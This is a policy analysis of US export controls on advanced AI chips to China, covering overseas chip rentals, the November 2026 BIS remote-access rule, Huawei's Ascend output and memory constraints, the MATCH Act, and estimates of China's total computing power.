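If ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, orders 10,000 B200s for Malaysia through its Singapore subsidiary, the order counts as Chinese because the parent company is Chinese. S. 4456 would require BIS to refuse the licence.

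If a Malaysian company orders the same chips and rents all of them to ByteDance, the headquarters test applies to the Malaysian company, which passes. ByteDance can then run the same jobs in the same building. It has less control, since the owner can end the contract and ByteDance cannot ship the chips home.

A foreign landlord can differ little from a Chinese company. DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore, began as the overseas arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. Those origins do not count under the headquarters test.

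### Who rents, and where

The best-documented cases come from newspaper investigations. Parekh's *AI* (2026) recounts Wall Street Journal reporting from November 2026 on several Malaysian sites. The chip counts below come from earlier reports in the Journal and, for Tencent, the Financial Times.

| Chinese customer | Owner or operator | Place | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s planned; roughly $2.5 billion of hardware |
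| ByteDance | DayOne | Malaysia and other countries | Nearly 70% of DayOne's business |
| Alibaba | A site backed by the investment company BlackRock | Senawang, Malaysia | Nvidia servers planned; number unknown |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips, bought for about $100 million |
| Tencent | Datasection | Osaka, Japan, and elsewhere | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips |

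The Aolani project would have the 8-bit speed of about 82,000 H200s. Nvidia probably delivered between 80,000 and 130,000 H200s to China in 2026, so this one project could supply ByteDance with about as much computing power as the low end of that range, using a generation of chips that the US government never approved for China. DayOne's figure is harder to interpret because the company mainly leases buildings and electricity, and its revenue does not show how many chips those buildings contain.

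In these cases, Singapore is mostly a headquarters or trading centre. Megaspeed, for example, is based there but has rented computing power to Chinese companies from sites in Malaysia. Malaysia has more land and electricity available and has attracted over $34 billion of data-centre investment. Industry leaders told the Journal that it could become the world's second-largest data-centre hub after Virginia, largely because of Chinese customers.

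### The missing total

Nobody has published a reliable figure for all the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS did not give one when it announced its new rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes. The available numbers measure something wider or something else:

- Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have imported some $80 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to a former National Security Council official whom Parekh cites. At the price per chip implied by the Aolani project, about $69,000, that is 1.15 million chips. American and local companies use many of them.
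- Culper Research, a short seller, estimates that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue last fiscal year, including sales to customers outside China. That would be more than $40 billion, but it mixes rentals with direct sales and smuggling, and a short seller profits if Nvidia's shares fall.
- Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026 statistics. They leave out chips that Malaysian companies buy and rent to Chinese customers.

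Even a tenth of the imports into those three countries would be 115,000 chips, more than in any case in the table. Rented capacity is therefore probably at least comparable to the legal H200 trade, and could be several times larger.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The rule controls the physical chip according to what the buyer will do with it, and does not define renting a chip as an export.

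The rule covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean reseller. It also covers later changes in use. If a Malaysian operator buys B200s for local banks and then rents them to Alibaba, it needs a licence at that point, even though the chips have not moved. BIS can require this because its powers already cover a new use of an item within a foreign country.

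BIS will decide case by case whether to license exports of chips that Chinese customers would rent abroad. This is more lenient than its policy on direct sales to China, where it presumes denial for Blackwell chips. BIS could therefore refuse to license one B200 for a customer in Beijing but approve 10,000 in Malaysia for the same customer to rent. A ban that applied only to buyers from countries of concern would not prevent this, because the buyer would be the Malaysian company renting out the chips.

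The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. But ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems, and the chips that run them can also train a language model. A data-centre owner would have to rely on the tenant's word or monitor its work closely enough to tell which of the two the chips were being used for.

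### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

The rule sets the threshold for a significant volume at an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. To find how many chips stay within it, divide by the TPP of one chip:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

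The 333 B200s would fill 42 eight-chip servers and draw about 0.6 megawatts. That is a small part of a modern data centre, but they could still do useful work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, and 757 chips of the same speed would need about five months. The threshold mainly limits developers who want to train much larger models or run them for many millions of users.

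The threshold can apply jointly to "linked data centers", which are sites that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Without this provision, an operator could put 300 B200s in each of ten neighbouring buildings and treat them as ten small data centres. Because of the provision, Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

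A Chinese company could still rent 333 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 3,330. That would work for inference, because each site can serve users separately, but it would work badly for training a single large model. Connecting the sites well enough to train on them together could also make them count as linked data centres. The linking provision is therefore strongest against training, the use of rented chips that worries BIS most.

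### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

A data centre that was already above the threshold on 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues to serve its Chinese customers without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

The chips have already arrived, so the penalty applies to future exports. An operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation has a strong reason to comply. An operator that has already filled its data center and signed a five-year contract with a Chinese tenant has less to lose, though it would still want spare parts and technical support.

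The legal basis for this part of the rule is also open to challenge. Operators built these data centres while BIS's 2009 opinion still stood. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about the legal status of those earlier projects "significant but contestable". Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards, but the 90-day period will be nearly over by then.

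### Five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who rents the chips. A Malaysian operator now needs permission to buy B200s even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American cloud company does not, provided the exporter or other supplier meets the reporting requirements. If the American company rented more than the threshold to ByteDance, the separate worldwide requirement for Chinese customers would still apply.

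That worldwide scope matters because operators can build elsewhere. Tencent rents chips from a Japanese company, and Japan is not on the list of five countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, and Entity List designations for the companies involved.

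The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. The administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule, but took 18 months to do so. The official Parekh cites argues that this delay helped China more than any direct chip sale.

Morrison Foerster notes that repealing the Diffusion Rule also removes its export classification for model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips therefore does not face that additional control when it copies the weights to China.

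### What Congress would add

BIS's approach doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because they are never exported. As Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can therefore build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers, so BIS could regulate it wherever the chips were.

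Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025. He told Congress that cloud access gives China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It mainly gives the executive authority over rentals, though some accounts describe it as a ban on them. BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and amounts of computing power needed a licence.

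The negotiated defence bill would go further than the November rule by obliging the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. Under the rule alone, a later administration could drop the requirement by amending the regulation. Unless the bill's final text also specifies when licences must be refused, officials could reject Blackwell sales to China, as the law requires, but approve Blackwell rentals to the same companies.

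The rule's origins suggest that this discretion could matter. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly on Megaspeed. Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. An administration this divided could grant many licences or very few, depending on which department prevailed.

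### Is a rented chip easier to control?

People who defend rentals argue that they leave the United States with more control than sales do. The United States cannot recover a chip once it is in Shanghai, but it can still exert pressure over one in Malaysia, and the owner can rent that chip to another customer. Chinese developers also keep writing their programs for Nvidia's software. An Nvidia representative told the Journal that "America cannot win the AI race unless America’s AI infrastructure wins worldwide". Parekh largely agrees, and adds that two administrations knew about the rentals and chose to allow them.

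Critics answer that a rented chip does the same calculations as a purchased one, so if the purpose of the bans is to keep China from training powerful models, the owner's nationality does not matter. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said of the most advanced chips, "We cannot let China get these chips, period."

The ability to cut customers off is most effective against inference. A company that serves its users from rented chips loses the service when the contract ends, but a company that uses them for training keeps whatever it has already trained. At 40% of their rated speed, 36,000 B200s could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than 50 times the computation needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A developer given three months' notice could therefore finish training a very large model and transfer it to its own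 country.

The threat also has to be credible, and for years it was not. The United States could have pressed companies renting out chips to drop their Chinese customers at any time after 2022, but it let the business grow until Malaysian companies, American suppliers and international banks all had money in it. They now have a reason to oppose a cut-off. However, the first weeks of the new rule showed that the United States can still disrupt the trade quickly.

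### The first three weeks

Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to hold deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Banks suspended loans for related projects. One executive in the region complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. Shipments on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December to arrive, if they meet certain conditions.

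Some sellers have been much stricter than the rule requires. Stan reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026) that they told neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, they would supply no chips if any of the capacity was for Chinese companies. Under the rule, having Chinese tenants does not trigger a licence requirement for up to 333 B200s per site, and operators can apply for more. Nvidia had previously asked its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers below a share that varied from 30 to 49%, and to push out Chinese managers and investors.

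For now, this caution makes the rule much stricter in practice than on paper, though it may fade once BIS explains the rule and grants some licences. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Nanos and colleagues work, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that operators have delayed or cancelled. That sum is hard to convert into a number of chips, because cloud contracts can run for years and include much more than hardware.

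Much of the capacity is likely to go to other customers. Owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese tenants, and Asian operators are looking for American buyers. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. Such a small drop suggests that other customers want most of the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent. However, existing Chinese tenants have until February to leave, and the price could fall further when they do.

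Malaysia's government has said it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. It has reason to cooperate, because BIS could restrict the supply of chips to the whole country, but it could also lose a lot if the tenants who attracted the investment left. China has threatened countermeasures against the United States.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and using overseas sites for inference. That fits the rule, which leaves room for inference at many small sites. It would reverse the recent pattern. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips. They would need many more chips inside China to bring that work home. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s there, and smuggled Blackwell servers cost several times the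 American price, so much of the extra supply would have to come from Chinese manufacturers.

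## Chinese-made chips as a replacement

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, according to the median estimate of the research group Epoch AI. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to make the same number. Together the chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which equals about 23 million H100s.

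### What China can make in 2026

Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's. It uses 16-bit speeds for Huawei's older 910C, which does not handle 8-bit numbers natively. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the figures also work as H200 equivalents.

Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory Huawei can get for each chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100 equivalents |
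|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old stockpile of Samsung memory, and smuggling in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign memory that US rules now bar from China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of this memory to run out this year, so Huawei cannot repeat that part of its output in 2027.

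The 950DT figures may also be too high for 2026. Broker research summarised in CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) forecasts that volume supply will begin only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without the 950DT, Huawei's total for the year would fall to about 720,000 H100 equivalents. Estimates for earlier years vary even more. For 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* implies about 300,000 910C chips, while Epoch AI counts 800,000 Ascend chips of all types.

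Cambricon is the next largest Chinese designer. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan's analysts expect it to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from its manufacturer in 2026, up from at most 30,000 in 2025. Those figures count chips when their wafers enter production. A finished module takes about eight months, so many of the 2026 chips will reach customers in 2027. 3DTested also reports that Bloomberg's sources gave a higher target of 500,000.

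Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing output. On that assumption, all Chinese companies together will add roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, or about 480,000 Nvidia B300s. Khawam's figures imply less than half as much.

### An Ascend beside the H200 and B200

The 950DT is the Ascend that Huawei intends for training and for generating text:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
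|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,000 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 2,000 | Not supported | 9,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 or 144 | 141 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |

The 950DT has half the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it is a much better substitute for inference than for training. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's output, has the same processor but only 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it to process prompts, which depends more on arithmetic speed than on bandwidth. It is more than three times as fast as Nvidia's H20 on 8-bit arithmetic, but the H20 has two and a half times its memory bandwidth.

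Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200. That ranking seems to compare the Ascend's 4-bit speed with the Nvidia chips' 8-bit speed, which is fair only for models that still work well at 4-bit precision.

The 950DT has a TPP of 8,000 by the measure in S. 4456, far below the restriction threshold of 21,000. Its successor, the 960DT, would double that to 16,000, about the same as the H200's. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in early 2027 with 9.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than a B200 has. Epoch AI expects the 970, the first Ascend with nearly the B200's arithmetic speed, in late 2028. An 18-month ban that began this month would have ended by then.

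### Printing circuits without EUV

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. SMIC prints finer details than one exposure allows by dividing a pattern into several and printing them one after another. Every extra exposure takes time and must line up precisely with the previous one.

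SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. Huawei therefore has to get most of its planned improvement by using more silicon in each chip, which makes yield more important.

Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, a larger die is more likely to contain one:

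yield = e^(−area × defects per square millimetre)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and Huawei reduced them to about 400 in the 950. At that defect rate, the smaller size raises the yield from 18% to 35%, and a wafer provides enough working dies for about 31 chips instead of nine. The 950 is slower than the 910C on 16-bit arithmetic, but Huawei gets roughly twice as much computing power from each wafer. Actual yields may be higher, partly because manufacturers can switch off the faulty part of a die and still sell it.

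Even at these low yields, Huawei could make all its 950s for the year from about 3,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and called the estimate conservative. JP Morgan is more cautious about SMIC, and phone chips take up some of the capacity. Still, the supply of processor dies probably does not limit Huawei's output this year.

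### Memory is the tightest limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through them. It sits beside the processor and supplies it with data much faster than ordinary memory can. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate production. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks.

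China's main memory maker, CXMT, is now trying to produce its own HBM. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. But Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. That casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM this year.

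*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory for the 960DT. US rules classify a package of processor and memory by its processor, and smugglers reportedly exploit this. They have packaging companies attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to need a licence, ship the packages to Hong Kong, and later heat them to remove the memory. A Shenzhen broker said the price of a unit of HBM had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes the whole chip sells for about $20,000. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but Huawei's request to its customers is a strong sign of shortage.

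Huawei has also designed its own HBM, with a connection to the processor twice as wide as the latest industry standard. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company will present the design in February 2027. A wider connection could get more bandwidth out of less advanced memory dies, but Huawei still needs a factory that can make and stack them in large numbers.

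Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM would raise the share to about 11%. Epoch AI estimates that this would cost more than $40 billion and considers it implausible. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted, it would cost several hundred billion dollars.

### Software

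Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia and its customers have refined for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Poor software leaves a processor waiting for data, so two chips with the same rated speed can do very different amounts of work. Huawei's 910C has about 80% of the H100's rated speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

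Training is the harder test for the software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia when it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping on site. Huawei has since released much of CANN as open source, and it built the 950 to support CUDA's programming style. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei's goal as an Ascend chip that can run every AI model.

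### Large clusters and their power bill

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables so that they can work almost as one machine, and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's comparable rack of 72 Blackwell chips performs about 180 quadrillion. Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast but uses more than five times as many chips.

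The Huawei system also draws nearly four times as much power as the Nvidia rack, about 560 kilowatts compared with 145. It uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation, so a data centre with a fixed power supply gets less than half as much computing from it. Matching one Nvidia rack's computing with Huawei chips would take about 190 extra kilowatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs roughly $130,000 a year, which is small next to the nearly $3 million that 72 Nvidia chips cost at $40,000 each. All 1.5 million of this year's Ascend chips would need about 2.2 gigawatts at the same power per chip, a tiny part of what China adds to its electricity supply each year. The extra power raises costs for Huawei's customers but is unlikely to stop them from buying its chips.

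Communication between chips becomes a bigger problem as the clusters grow. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips, called a SuperPoD, by the end of 2026. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. In the SuperPoD, chips in the same rack communicate directly, but traffic between distant chips shares links that can become congested. Performance depends heavily on whether the software can keep most of the traffic local.

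Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement well. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and run, and the messages between chips are very short. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the SuperPoD handles other work.

Clusters also do nothing about the shortage of chips. All the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would fill 39 SuperPoDs.

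### The protected-market objection

Opponents argue, as Sacks did, that export bans send China's orders to Huawei and so help it catch up. Huawei can spend the revenue on better designs and on its suppliers' factories. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find and fix faults in the software, which makes the chips more attractive to later customers. After a few years, Huawei might have a product that could compete without protection.

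In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said US export controls had given Chinese companies the drive and government support to develop faster. He put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at about 50%, down from nearly 95% four years earlier. That month he also told investors that it was clearly wrong to assume China could not make AI chips.

There is evidence for each step of the argument:

- Demand has moved to Chinese suppliers. The research firm TrendForce projected that they would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect much more.
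- Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, Tom's Hardware reports. It has also moved the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.
- DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

None of this shows how much American policy contributed, because Beijing has been pushing in the same direction. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. That drive began before the first American rule on AI chips in 2022. China set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and made the industry a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Beijing also limits imports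 of the H200, so Huawei would have a largely protected market even if Washington licensed every sale.

The other main reply is that extra demand cannot produce extra chips if Huawei is already selling all it can make. According to broker research in CFi.CN, capacity rather than demand limits the supply of the 950DT. Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with orders, according to Peddie. On this view, allowing more Nvidia chips into China would add to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales much.

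This reply is strongest for the next year or two. Over time, Chinese chipmakers can use revenue and reliable orders to fund more memory factories and better yields, even if they cannot buy an EUV machine. The software part of the argument also doesn't depend on making more chips, because developers short of computing power have a strong incentive to get more out of each Ascend, and what they learn will still be useful when chips are plentiful. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but thinks the process has barely begun, since Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

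BIS already keeps Blackwell out of China, so an 18-month ban would probably add little to Huawei's protection. The objection would be stronger against a ban that Congress kept renewing.

### Few chips to spare for export

Huawei has few confirmed exports of AI chips, though it would have good reason to sell abroad if it were short of customers. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of older Ascends to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a deal. Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to a headline carried by Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The headline does not include the number of chips involved.

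Foreign buyers also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. But the shortage in China is enough to explain the limited exports, since Huawei has little reason to send chips to Malaysia while ByteDance and Alibaba want more than it can supply. Chinese exports could grow if memory production catches up, and they would then compete with Nvidia in countries that the ban on Blackwell sales to China does not cover.

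### Observations that would settle the dispute

The two accounts predict different things if Chinese companies can buy many more Nvidia chips:

| | If demand limits Huawei | If manufacturing limits Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend sales | Fall, leaving unsold stock | Stay close to output |
| Huawei's production plans | Shrink with its orders | Follow the supply of memory and working dies |
| New factories for memory and processors | Investors delay them | Government money keeps them on schedule |

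Software needs a separate test, which is whether laboratories that have moved their training to Ascend stay there once they can buy Nvidia chips again. If they stay, the scarcity will have done Nvidia lasting damage. If they return to Nvidia, as DeepSeek did with R2, American chips are still attractive enough to undo much of the scarcity's effect.

Current evidence suggests that manufacturing rather than demand limits Huawei's chip sales. Huawei has asked buyers to supply their own memory, which a company with too few buyers would not do. The most informative test would be to see how its customers behave when Nvidia chips are easy to get. That has not happened yet, because Beijing kept out most H200s after Washington licensed them in 2026.

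In June 2026 James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate to the U.S. House of Representatives, proposed an annual report on Chinese AI that would cover Huawei's and Cambricon's output, factory yields, progress in HBM and the use of their chips abroad. His proposal does not include the chip designers' unfilled orders or unsold stock, which would be the most direct evidence of demand.

### What the MATCH Act would restrict

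A chip ban loses its purpose if China can make equivalent chips, so it depends on keeping Chinese factories from improving. The MATCH Act, the third chip measure in the defence bill, deals with those factories. The version House members introduced in April, US Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has two main parts, though the negotiators may have changed the details.

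The first would bar sales of important chipmaking machines to any Chinese-owned factory. It would cover all immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its advanced chips, regardless of performance, as well as the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM. Some of these tools can still reach China freely. Epoch AI notes that US rules restrict the etching tools made by the American company Lam Research but not those made by Japan's Tokyo Electron.

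The second would almost completely cut off any plant in China that makes advanced chips, and all plants belonging to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and several others. Suppliers could not sell these plants anything that US rules can cover, including foreign products with any controlled American content, and could not repair or update the plants' existing machines. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt.

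The United States would first ask allies to adopt the same controls. If they did not do so within 150 days, it would apply its own rules to their companies, using the American technology in the companies' machines as the legal basis. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. The controls would expire after five years.

### Why servicing matters

China relies on 343 imported DUV machines for its advanced chips, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026). A ban on new sales would leave these machines running. The first Chinese-built immersion machine is not ready for production.

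Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and a steady supply of parts. American companies are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do and keep full-time staff there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers are Chinese and could go to work for SMIC. Parts would be harder to replace, though Chinese companies and unauthorised dealers could supply some, including light sources for lithography machines. China's own etching and deposition tools are nearly good enough for advanced chips, but its lithography machines are not. The act would probably make production slower and more expensive before it stopped any of it, and it could do the most damage in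 lithography.

Restricting China's access to foreign chipmaking tools would also create protected markets for Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese chipmaker that cannot get a Japanese etching tool will buy a Chinese one, and the chipmaker's engineers will help improve it. The argument about Huawei's chips therefore applies to tools too, except that Chinese tools are already near the frontier in some categories.

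### Allied resistance and timing

ASML publicly opposed the MATCH Act on 9 December, according to Boero (2026), in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch government says it should decide what Dutch companies may export, and its trade minister arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had suggested that the measure was too broad and might be delayed until 2027, but the text released on 8 December included it.

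If the defence bill became law in mid-December with the April deadlines, the controls on allied companies would apply from about mid-May 2027, or mid-August with the extension. Chinese factories would have five to eight months to stock up on machines and parts. They would then face the restrictions for 10 to 13 months of an 18-month Blackwell ban, too short for many machines to wear out. The MATCH Act could therefore do little to reduce China's chip output during the first ban. Its effect would come mostly between 2028 and 2031, when CXMT plans to expand its HBM production and Huawei expects to approach the B200's performance.

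## The net effect on computing power and AI capability

By early 2026, Chinese companies could use AI chips with the combined power of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. They rented more than a third of that power abroad. A Blackwell ban would reduce the total by less than the power of the chips it blocked, because companies would make up part of the loss:

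net loss = computing power removed × (1 − replacement rate)

Suppose a ban keeps out chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and companies respond by smuggling and renting an extra 40,000 H100s' worth. The replacement rate is 40%, and the net loss is 60,000 H100s' worth. The replacement rate excludes chips that Huawei would have made or smugglers would have brought in without the ban.

### Adding up the four channels

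China's usable computing power, in H100 equivalents, is the sum of licensed imports, smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese-made chips:

| Channel | In use by early 2026 | 90% range | Added during 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 100,000 | Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 400,000 | Assumption: about the same as in 2025 |
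| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 500,000 | Assumption: a fifth of the AI chips that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand imported |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 1,100,000 | Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, scaled up to the whole industry |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.1 million | |

The figures for early 2026 are ChinaTalk's. The 2026 additions are much less certain, and the two assumptions could each be wrong by half or more. ChinaTalk calculated its overall range by adding the low ends of its four estimates, then adding the high ends. The total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the true range is probably narrower.

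The next day, ChinaTalk published a second estimate based on the computing power needed to train and serve China's models. It also came to about 2.8 million, though the method involved more guesswork. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the table that are physically in China.

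Other researchers' estimates for single channels differ more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, largely because it assumes more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts rentals between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper figure is all the capacity cloud companies had available to rent, and King thinks the true number is probably near the lower one.

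Some chips could easily be counted twice. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may belong under smuggling and the rest under rentals, but no chip belongs under both. An Ascend built with smuggled memory counts once, as a Chinese-made chip. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong do not count until Beijing allows them in.

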